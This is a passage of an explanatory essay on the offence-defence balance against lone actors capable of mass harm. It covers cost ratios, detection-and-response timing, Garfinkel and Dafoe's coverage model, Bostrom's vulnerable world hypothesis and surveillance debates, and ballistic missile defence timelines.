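# Offence and defence when one actor can cause mass harm faster than defenders can respond

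## What the offence-defence balance means and why time and coverage decide it

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. Analysts often measure it as a ratio of what the two sides spend. The term comes from the study of war, and writers on computer security, biosecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) now use it as well.

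A single actor is one person, small group or AI system that can act without the cooperation of a state or a large organisation. Suppose such an actor could attack any one of a thousand towns tomorrow, and a trained team in the right town could stop the attack. The defenders must either put a team in every town beforehand or learn which town is in danger early enough to send a team there. If they can do neither, the team's skill makes no difference.

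### A ratio of costs, and what it leaves out

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the offence-defence balance its classic treatment in 1978. He separated the relative value of spending on attack and on defence from first-strike advantage, which a side gains by moving first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recount in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that most later scholars kept the part about spending and neglected first-strike advantage. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that first-strike advantage was a distinct concept and should have its own name.

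The remaining way to define the offence-defence balance is as a ratio of costs. In the simplest version, which Sean Lynn-Jones offered in 1995, the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million. Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Their definition differs from his in an important way, because it lets the ratio change as the defender spends more. Lynn-Jones's ratio is constant, so $6 million must be just enough to defeat a defender who spends $2 million.

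The spending question and the timing question are also more closely linked than this history suggests. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, considers a surprise strike that turns an attacker's 1:2 disadvantage into a 2:1 advantage. The strike decides the war if conquest requires only a 1.5:1 advantage, but achieves little if it requires 3:1.

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the offence-defence balance was too vague a notion to support a theory. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, collects later forms of this objection. Critics say that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, and that states misjudge the balance anyway. They also say that Van Evera's definition, which includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy, is so broad that the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy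 comes close to a tautology. Lynn-Jones supports the theory and thinks many of the standard criticisms are unpersuasive, but he concedes that scholars should stop looking for "the" balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree, and hold that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

That reply works, but it means that a verdict about one kind of attack does not carry over to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February 2026, cites a study that finds offence has the advantage in biosecurity. In October 2025, an update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, had left open whether offence or defence has the advantage in computer security.

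Lynn-Jones also describes a way to measure a balance for land warfare. Each year the US Army would stage a battle at its training centre at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would spend a fixed budget on whatever weapons seemed best. The attacking commander's budget would rise until the attack succeeded at a set rate, which could be 70, 90 or 100 per cent but would have to stay the same from year to year. The balance would be the sum the attacker needed. Lynn-Jones would exclude nuclear weapons because they might give the defender an absolute advantage.

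The Fort Irwin design is sensible for comparing tanks with anti-tank guns, but its defenders know which position they have to hold and that an attack is coming. Defenders facing a single actor with many possible targets may not know which target to protect or that an attack is coming at all.

### The timing condition

People who protect buildings have always had to account for time. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a US military design standard for electronic security systems, follows a principle of "Detect, Delay, and Respond", which requires the time between detecting an intruder and the response arriving to be shorter than the time the intruder needs to do the damage. The security writer Winn Schwartau puts a similar rule as an inequality, P > D + R, in which the protection time P must exceed the detection time D plus the reaction time R.

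For mass harm it helps to split the reaction into a decision and an action:

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

The left side is the defenders' response time. The right side is the time to irreversible harm, which runs from the first observable step of an attack until most of its damage can no longer be prevented. A response prevents the harm only if the inequality holds.

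Schwartau's example is a robbery at a jeweller's. The alarm goes off within about a second. The police take 20 seconds to assess the call and 20 more to reach a patrol car, which then needs between one and four minutes to arrive. The robbers reckon on two minutes. A plain window gives no protection time, so the shop depends entirely on the police. With glass that holds for three minutes, the police arrive before it breaks if the car is quick, because the whole response takes about 101 seconds. If the car is slow, the response takes 281 seconds and the robbers have gone. Whether the glass is enough therefore depends on how long the car takes to arrive.

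Police may recover a jeweller's stolen goods after a robbery, but when an attack kills many people, a late response saves only the people the attack has not yet reached.

Surprise lengthens the time defenders take to notice an attack, even if the attack itself is no faster. Van Evera notes that secrecy makes surprise attack easier by hiding the preparations from the victim, and that it delays states' reactions to one another's military build-ups. Similarly, a barrier gives defenders time to respond only after they know an attacker is there. If an intruder needs ten minutes to cut through a fence and the only alarm is on the door behind it, nobody is responding during those ten minutes, so they add to the time for noticing even if the builders counted them as delay.

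Attackers commonly need several actions to complete an attack, and each gives defenders a chance to detect it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes of computer intrusions. If an attack took seven steps and each carried an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, defenders would discover slightly more than half of such attacks. Assuming independence favours the defenders, since an attacker who can evade one detector can often evade the next. Defenders also need time to respond, and they have nearly all of it if they discover the attack at the first step but may have none by the seventh.

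The decision in the middle also takes time, because defenders need to avoid acting on false alarms. A police force that sends a car to every false alarm will soon have none available, and people want to be surer before they order a more drastic response. A defender can shorten this delay by deciding in advance what to do on a given signal, but will then sometimes act on a false alarm.

The last term, action, includes travel. One team at the centre of a country may meet the condition for nearby towns but not for distant ones. If the attack ends before anyone can travel to the target, only defenders already there can help, so defence becomes a problem of coverage.

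### Spreading a defence over many points

Garfinkel and Dafoe, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supply the mathematics for coverage. They start from a contest success function, a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for every pair of investments:

$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Here $A$ is what the attacker invests, $D$ is what the defender invests, and $S$ measures the outcome. $S$ might be the territory an army takes, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. Investments can be measured in money, military capability or the welfare each side gives up.

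They draw two measures of the balance from this function. One divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that would reach a chosen level of success. A higher figure means an easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. The other is the level of success an attacker can expect at a fixed ratio of investment between the two sides. Both measures can change as investment grows, even when both sides increase theirs at the same rate. In a shorter piece for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that such changes are easier to foresee than the effect of a wholly new weapon. Forecasters have a poor record with new weapons. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence.

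Scale matters because attackers can bypass a defence that has gaps. A wall along half a border, for example, is worth much less than half as much as a complete one. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, in significant part because of cost. Germany's 1940 plan exploited that gap. They think it plausible that the war would have favoured the defence noticeably more if both sides had had twice the resources.

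To generalise from walls, they divide the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could strike, into separate points. Each side covers each point to some degree, up to a maximum. A local contest at each point has its own outcome, and a further rule combines these outcomes into the result of the whole attack. Four conditions are together sufficient for a pattern in which growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones:

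- Local defence superiority: where the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves roughly nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point, and gets through there.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

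Gap exploitation accounts for the attacker's early gains. More spending is guaranteed to make the defender safe eventually only if the other three conditions all hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt, for example, that missile defence can reach saturation, but defence does reach it in their model of the search for software flaws.

Their model of a front puts numbers to this. An army attacks a border with $N$ points. To break through at a point it needs $B$ times as many troops as the defender has there, and neither side can usefully put more than $M$ units in one place. Four assumptions simplify the battle:

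- Breaking through at a point means destroying all the defenders there, and each side's losses grow in proportion to the size of the other's force.
- All points are alike.
- No reinforcements arrive during the battle.
- The defender cannot anticipate where the attacker will strike.

The best plan for the defender is then to spread out evenly. The best plan for the attacker is to mass at full strength at as many points as possible. Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The size of the force that gets through is

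$$E[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\Big\{0,\ \max\{0, \min\{M,\ A - M(i-1)\}\} - B \cdot \min\{M,\ D/N\}\Big\}$$

The formula looks worse than it is. The attacker fills one point after another up to the limit $M$ until the troops run out, and at each of those points the defenders, who number $D/N$, cancel $B$ attackers apiece. Take 10 points, a 2:1 ratio for breaking through and a maximum of 1 unit per point, and give both sides equal forces:

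| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers through at each point struck | Total through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With 1 unit each, the attacker masses everything at one point and meets a tenth of the defending army. Doubling both armies helps the attacker, who now breaks through in two places. By 5 units each, the defenders reach saturation, which means they cover every point of the attack surface well enough to stop a full-strength assault there. They need only half the attacker's maximum at each point, because in this example each defender is worth two attackers.

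The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the pattern reasonably well. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced the German army to spread out over many plausible beaches. They then landed so many troops that Sword Beach became congested, a sign that they were near the most they could usefully land. Even so, they took several times as many casualties as the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every plausible beach more easily, and that with far smaller ones, the Allies could not have landed enough troops to achieve their objectives.

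The third assumption, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, links coverage to time. It means the defenders' response time is longer than the battle, so the timing condition fails at every point that lacks a sufficient garrison. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for reinforcements does not appear to upset the basic mechanism. They acknowledge that their general model has only one round and cannot represent coverage that changes over time. They expect the pattern to hold with further rounds, but they have not explored the question in depth. Leaving out time is a modest gap in a model of war between armies, but it omits half of the problem when an attack may be over in minutes or go unnoticed for days.

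### One attacker and a thousand targets

Garfinkel and Dafoe analyse what happens when both armies grow. The figures below extend their formula to an attacker who stays small while the number of targets grows, a case their article does not work out.

Suppose the attacker stays at 1 unit, enough for one full-strength strike, and the other settings don't change. To stop that strike wherever it comes, the defender needs half a unit at every point, which is 5 units for 10 points and 500 units for 1,000 points. The ratio of defensive to offensive spending rises from 5:1 to 500:1 even though the attacker's force has not grown. In general, the defender must spend $N/B$ times as much as the attacker, as long as the attacker has no more than enough for one full-strength strike.

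The value of an additional unit of defence shrinks at the same rate. It keeps out 0.2 units of attackers at 10 points and 0.002 at 1,000. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI spending in computer security, uses a similar measure. It takes the insecurity that one more unit of attack adds and divides it by the insecurity that one more unit of defence removes. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. If the front starts undefended and each side adds one unit, the ratio is 5 at 10 points and 500 at 1,000.

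Instead of spreading 100 units evenly over 1,000 points, a defender could fully protect 200 of the points by placing a garrison of half a unit at each. If the defender chose these points at random and kept the choice secret, an attacker would hit a protected point a fifth of the time. On average, 0.8 units would get through, the same as with an even spread. But an even spread weakens every attack but stops none, while the secret garrisons would stop one attack in five completely. If a weakened attack would still be a catastrophe, the garrisons are the better choice as long as the attacker cannot find out where they are.

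Defence can still succeed, since governments outspend a lone attacker by far more than 500 to 1. The defender needs all 500 units to stop even the first attacker, but those units then protect against any number of attackers, because no point has room for more than 1 unit of attackers. A state can afford this when the points are a few dozen airports. But if every person is a separate point, a population of a million needs 500,000 units, and the defence must also keep up as new points appear.

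### Local safeguards, upstream control and deterrence

The garrisons in these examples are all local safeguards, meaning that each protects only the place, system or person it is attached to. Other examples are a guard at a door, a filter in a ventilation system and a patch on one computer. An AI model's refusal to help with an attack is also local, since it does nothing about other models. A local safeguard can work perfectly and still leave the attacker free to go elsewhere.

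Upstream control restricts access to the materials, knowledge or tools that an attacker needs to make a weapon. Nuclear material is the standard example. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* gives states and operators detailed guidance on protecting such material in use and in storage. Fences and guards at a storage site are local safeguards for the site itself, but they are also upstream control for any city that a bomb made from stolen material could destroy.

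Upstream control, which guards the sources of a dangerous material instead of its possible targets, can take fewer resources because there are fewer places to protect. If ten sites held all the material, and a site needed no more resources to protect than a city, 5 units of defence at the sites would give as much protection as 500 units spread across a thousand cities. Upstream control also gives defenders more time, because an attacker usually has to acquire the means well before using them. But like any other defence, it has to reach saturation, and one unguarded site leaves a gap. If the ingredient is common, or is knowledge that anyone can copy, guarding the sources may take at least as many resources as guarding the targets.

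When harm is very fast, acting early may be the only option. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on AI agents in finance, reaches this view by modelling an arms race between attackers and defenders. Its central claim is that only structural prevention reduces the part of the risk that is both system-wide and irreversible. Financial losses are very different from mass casualties, so this is a parallel rather than direct evidence, but it is consistent with the timing condition, under which no response can be fast enough once the time to irreversible harm is close to zero.

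Deterrence works on the attacker's decision, through the threat of punishment or retaliation, and leaves the targets and tools unchanged. It needs neither coverage nor speed, since the retaliation can come after the harm. Many theorists therefore count nuclear arsenals as a huge advantage for the defence, although a retaliatory missile does not protect any city from the first strike. Lynn-Jones explains their argument that a state that conquered a nuclear-armed rival would probably bring about its own destruction. He finds the historical evidence mixed. Great powers largely stopped trying to conquer one another, but smaller wars remained frequent, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept up an arms race that should have been unnecessary if nuclear weapons favoured defence so strongly.

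The threat also works only if the victims can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. States have territory, a population and a government that wants to survive, but a single actor may be anonymous or expect to die in the attack.

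## Bostrom's thought experiment: nuclear bombs that anyone could make

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if anyone could build a nuclear bomb, including people whom no threat would deter. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. The EA Forum's undated encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces this worry to 1945, when Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must inevitably destroy itself.

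Bostrom starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

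In this version Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. He has to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which spreads the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. Universities close their physics departments, and the unemployed physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly. One shows off by telling a colleague, and another publishes in protest at the ban. Scientists abroad also make the discovery independently.

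After a few cities have been destroyed, governments try to get rid of the materials used to make the bombs. Metal is too widespread to ban. Governments can stop glass production and seize batteries, but people hide some of these materials, and pieces of glass remain scattered around for years. City dwellers flee. Police raid homes and execute anyone found with banned materials on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to make another bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generators.

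### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
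- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

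Bostrom uses "easy nukes" as his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His other types cover accidents and cases in which ordinary incentives lead states or large populations to cause the damage.

### When one success is enough

Whether an attack is easy enough to create a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much a single attack destroys. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people spend a year making one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape, so this may fall short of a threat to civilisation. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill spends a year making a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He expects some group would probably destroy civilisation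 within a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nobody can deter, but this is an assumption, because nobody has measured the figure. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If they make 1,000 attempts and defenders stop 99% of them, 10 succeed on average. If each success kills a million people in one city, 10 million people die, which is less than 1% of the deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

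If a single success is fatal to civilisation, the same defence is almost worthless. When defenders stop each of $n$ attempts with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that they stop them all is

$$P(\text{no success}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of stopping every attempt is about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000, each attempt must fail with probability $0.9^{1/1000}$, or about 99.99%, which means defenders can miss only about one attempt in 9,500 on average.

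| Attempts | Average successes if defenders stop 99% | Chance that none succeeds if they stop 99% | Interception rate needed for a 90% chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 99.89% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 99.989% |
| 8,000 | 80 | practically zero | 99.9987% |

Independence means that the result of one attempt gives no information about the next. Real attempts would be linked, and the links could help or hurt. A defence might, for example, have a 99% chance of stopping every attempt and a 1% chance of stopping none. The average is still 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, but the chance that no attempt succeeds rises from almost zero to 99%. That is a huge improvement against a fatal biological agent, but against city bombs it replaces the likely loss of about ten cities with a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

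Attackers can also make the interception rate fall as attempts increase, either by copying a method that has already beaten the defence or by striking at the same time to overwhelm the response teams. But failed attempts can teach defenders what to look for.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the calculation over time. If $E$ actors each have a yearly probability $P$ of ending civilisation, they act independently and the first success is final, then the chance of surviving $y$ years is

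$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

The median survival time is roughly $0.7/(E \times P)$ years. To suggest how large $E$ might become, Sotos counted almost 180,000 people who had authored or co-authored at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the equation to that number and, with a yearly chance $P$ of one in a million for each person, puts the median survival time at 3.8 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people are actually engineering organisms. The result shows how sensitive survival is to the number of capable people, but it is not a forecast.

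Averages can also mislead. With 2,755 actors who each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a median of 251 years. If one of them has a 15% yearly chance instead, the median drops to 4.2 years. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) likewise argues that the kinds of people who might use a weapon matter at least as much as the weapon.

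The evidence about such people is more reassuring than their number alone suggests. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among 8 billion people a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they note that an attack on this scale is currently much harder for one person than for a group, and that a group's members usually have to share the motive. Few ideologies could supply that motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman list beliefs that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of the view that ethics should minimise suffering, though they had not yet seen any violent group explicitly adopt the last of these. A few groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to cause harm on this scale but were far from capable of it. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely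 unlikely to cause such harm in the near to medium term.

This matters for "moderately easy bio-doom", which takes a team of five. If all 8,000 people in the residual found partners, they would form 1,600 teams, and defenders would have to stop 99.993% of them to have a 90% chance that none succeeded. If only ten teams formed, stopping about 99% of them would be enough. But the difficulty of finding partners helps defenders only while the task needs a team, and Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that advances in biotechnology are reducing the skill it takes.

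### Secrecy, material controls and deterrence

Several familiar defences would remove either the opportunity to attack or the desire to do so. Bostrom thinks each is useful against some threats but none is a general solution.

Secrecy fails because many people can reveal or rediscover the same fact. If 1,000 physicists worked out the secret and each had an independent 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be about 1 in 23,000, as in the interception example. Scientists have seldom tried to censor themselves, and Bostrom finds most of their known attempts half-hearted and ineffectual, though he notes that a successful attempt might leave no public record.

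Material controls, a form of upstream control, fail when too much of the economy needs an ingredient, or when the ingredient is already widespread by the time anyone learns of the danger, as with glass and batteries. Bostrom still recommends such controls for parts of biotechnology as partial protection.

Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if punishment is certain. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. A halving makes a difference only when that number falls between the old size of the residual and half of it. If the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000, a halving covers about 0.3 of the roughly 3.9 factors of ten between 1 and 8,000, so it would change the outcome in about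 8% of cases.

Bostrom also favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A vulnerability closes when protection becomes good enough and affordable. This approach gives defenders more time, but it does not solve the problem if attackers keep their advantage for long periods.

### Catching people before they act

The remaining option is interception, which Bostrom argues would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether they could do so depends on how long it takes to deploy the technology destructively, how observable the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from conduct that nobody wants to prohibit.

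The answers affect whether defenders can meet the timing condition. Police have many chances to stop a project that takes five people a year, but almost none to stop one that takes ten minutes with objects already in a kitchen, even if they see it begin.

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs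 intimate body parts and can hide identities until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI systems and human overseers monitor the officers.

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could still save money overall by reducing crime and the cost of police, courts and prisons.

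Such a system would shorten the time it takes to notice an attack, but someone would still have to decide what to do and reach the attacker. It would also need complete coverage, because if a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom therefore holds that some vulnerabilities require strong global governance as well as preventive policing.

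Distinguishing plotters from innocent people may be the hardest part. Suppose the software flags 99% of 8,000 plotters each year and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocents for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even that ratio would require the software to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. Human review would remove many errors, but it would take time.

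### Is mass harm getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series that supported a common warning in the technology world, that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, found that an index of weapons' lethality had risen steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

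Hanson's objection counts against claims that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, which he acknowledges Bostrom's paper does not make. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball would break any earlier trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist and writer Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire might be practically unknown. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, one person might be able to start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but if it is right, the planet's earlier records of fire damage would have shown no cause for concern.

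This reply is weak because almost no record could count against the hypothesis. Nielsen concedes that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense. Even if a cheap device wiped out humanity, that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. He thinks discoveries such as nuclear weapons make the friendly view doubtful.

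This uncertainty affects policy, because Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Hanson worries that, without a good estimate of that probability, "bad cases make bad law", because extreme but unlikely disasters from too little governance are hard to weigh against extreme but unlikely disasters from too much.

### The danger from the watchers

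Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views, and that a captured world government might never allow political change again. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. But he warns against waiting for a clear threat, since a surveillance system would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. States could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate the system.

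That risk has precedents. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament committee's evidence that democratic governments have used spyware against their own citizens. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions and robust oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. A permanent system would also have to avoid capture every year. If the chance of an irreversible seizure of power were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be about 37%.

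Technical safeguards might lower the yearly risk. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation and giving each official only the information they need. Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would give very strong guarantees of liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the data they hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories, and is pessimistic about whether defensive technology could block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. These are research proposals, and no one has shown that any of them could withstand a government determined to misuse the system.

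Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to Bostrom's whole approach and see his paper as the most dramatic sign of where uncritical security thinking can lead. They ask who would define "humanity" and choose the means of protecting it, and fear that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a more sympathetic reply written for the same journal as Bostrom's article, thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures are meant to be proportionate to the threat. Their objection still applies to whoever would decide how large the threat is.

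Ćirković raises the more practical worry that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is thin evidence for the effect, but if surveillance did double the number of attempts, defenders would have to halve the share they missed to keep the same chance of stopping them all.

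He would rather map how inventions depend on one another, so that dangerous technologies can be identified in advance and research steered away from them. But Bostrom's own analysis suggests that a good map of black balls would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) argues for studying those who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe alongside the individuals who would want one. For the near term, Bostrom suggests more limited steps, such as tracking key materials and background checks for staff in certain laboratories, though he warns that these would cover only some scenarios and might not work for long.

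## Nuclear missiles and the limits of defending the target

Real nuclear weapons, unlike the "easy nukes" in Bostrom's thought experiment, need material that very few people can obtain. Nine states nevertheless have about 12,000 nuclear weapons in total. Nobody has used one in an attack since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

Defences at the target explain little of this. From 1972 to 2002, a treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) only limited defences against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The United States has spent more than $400 billion (in 2020 dollars) on missile defence since 1957. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, finds that none of the resulting systems has proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack.

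Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are evidence against a high yearly risk, but they don't show whether the risk is tiny or 1%. If the risk had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting this far. At 3% a year, the chance would have been about 8%.

### From launch to impact

An ICBM would take about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. Defenders can try to stop it in any of three phases:

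| Phase | Duration | What happens | Main difficulty for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | The rocket engines burn and produce a bright plume | Reaching the missile in time |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | The warhead coasts through space with debris and any decoys | Telling which object is the warhead |
| Re-entry | Less than a minute | The warhead falls through the atmosphere | Having interceptors close to the target |

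Sensors notice a launch within a minute, but defenders must also estimate the missile's path before they can aim at it. The American Physical Society modelled two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner. The approximate times, in seconds after launch, are:

| Event | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors first detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
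| Defenders can aim an interceptor | 65 | 45 |
| Last chance to hit it and protect the whole continental United States | 260 | 145 |

Defenders have 100 seconds to decide whether to intercept a Hwasong-18 and get an interceptor to it. An interceptor with a top speed of 5 km per second would cover less than 500 km in that time because it has to accelerate first. Safe bases are typically 500 km or more from the point of interception. The study concludes that interceptors on land, ships or aircraft would have little or no ability to defend the whole continental United States against this missile.

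Even these figures assume that defenders fire almost automatically. Thirty seconds of deliberation would use nearly a third of the time available against the Hwasong-18. A mistaken launch could also be very serious, because interceptors might have to fly over China, and any that missed would come down there or in Russia.

The midcourse phase gives defenders more time. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system now protecting the continental United States from ICBMs, works in this phase. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that destroys the warhead by steering into it. The kill vehicle's own sensors detect the warhead and the objects around it only about a minute before impact, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

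The atmosphere strips away lightweight decoys during re-entry, but only in about the last ten seconds. An interceptor that waits this long can protect only a single city or military base, so a country would need interceptors near every place it wanted to defend.

### How many missiles get through

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula from the missile-defence literature to work out what happens when both sides fire many missiles at once. Their example is a warship that defends itself with missiles of its own:

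$$E[S] = Q \cdot A \cdot (1-P)^{D/A}$$

The attacker fires $A$ missiles, and the defender fires $D$ interceptors, divided evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at with probability $P$ and cannot hit any other. Each surviving missile hits the target with probability $Q$. The formula gives $E[S]$, the average number of hits, and assumes for simplicity that $D/A$, the number of interceptors per missile, is a whole number.

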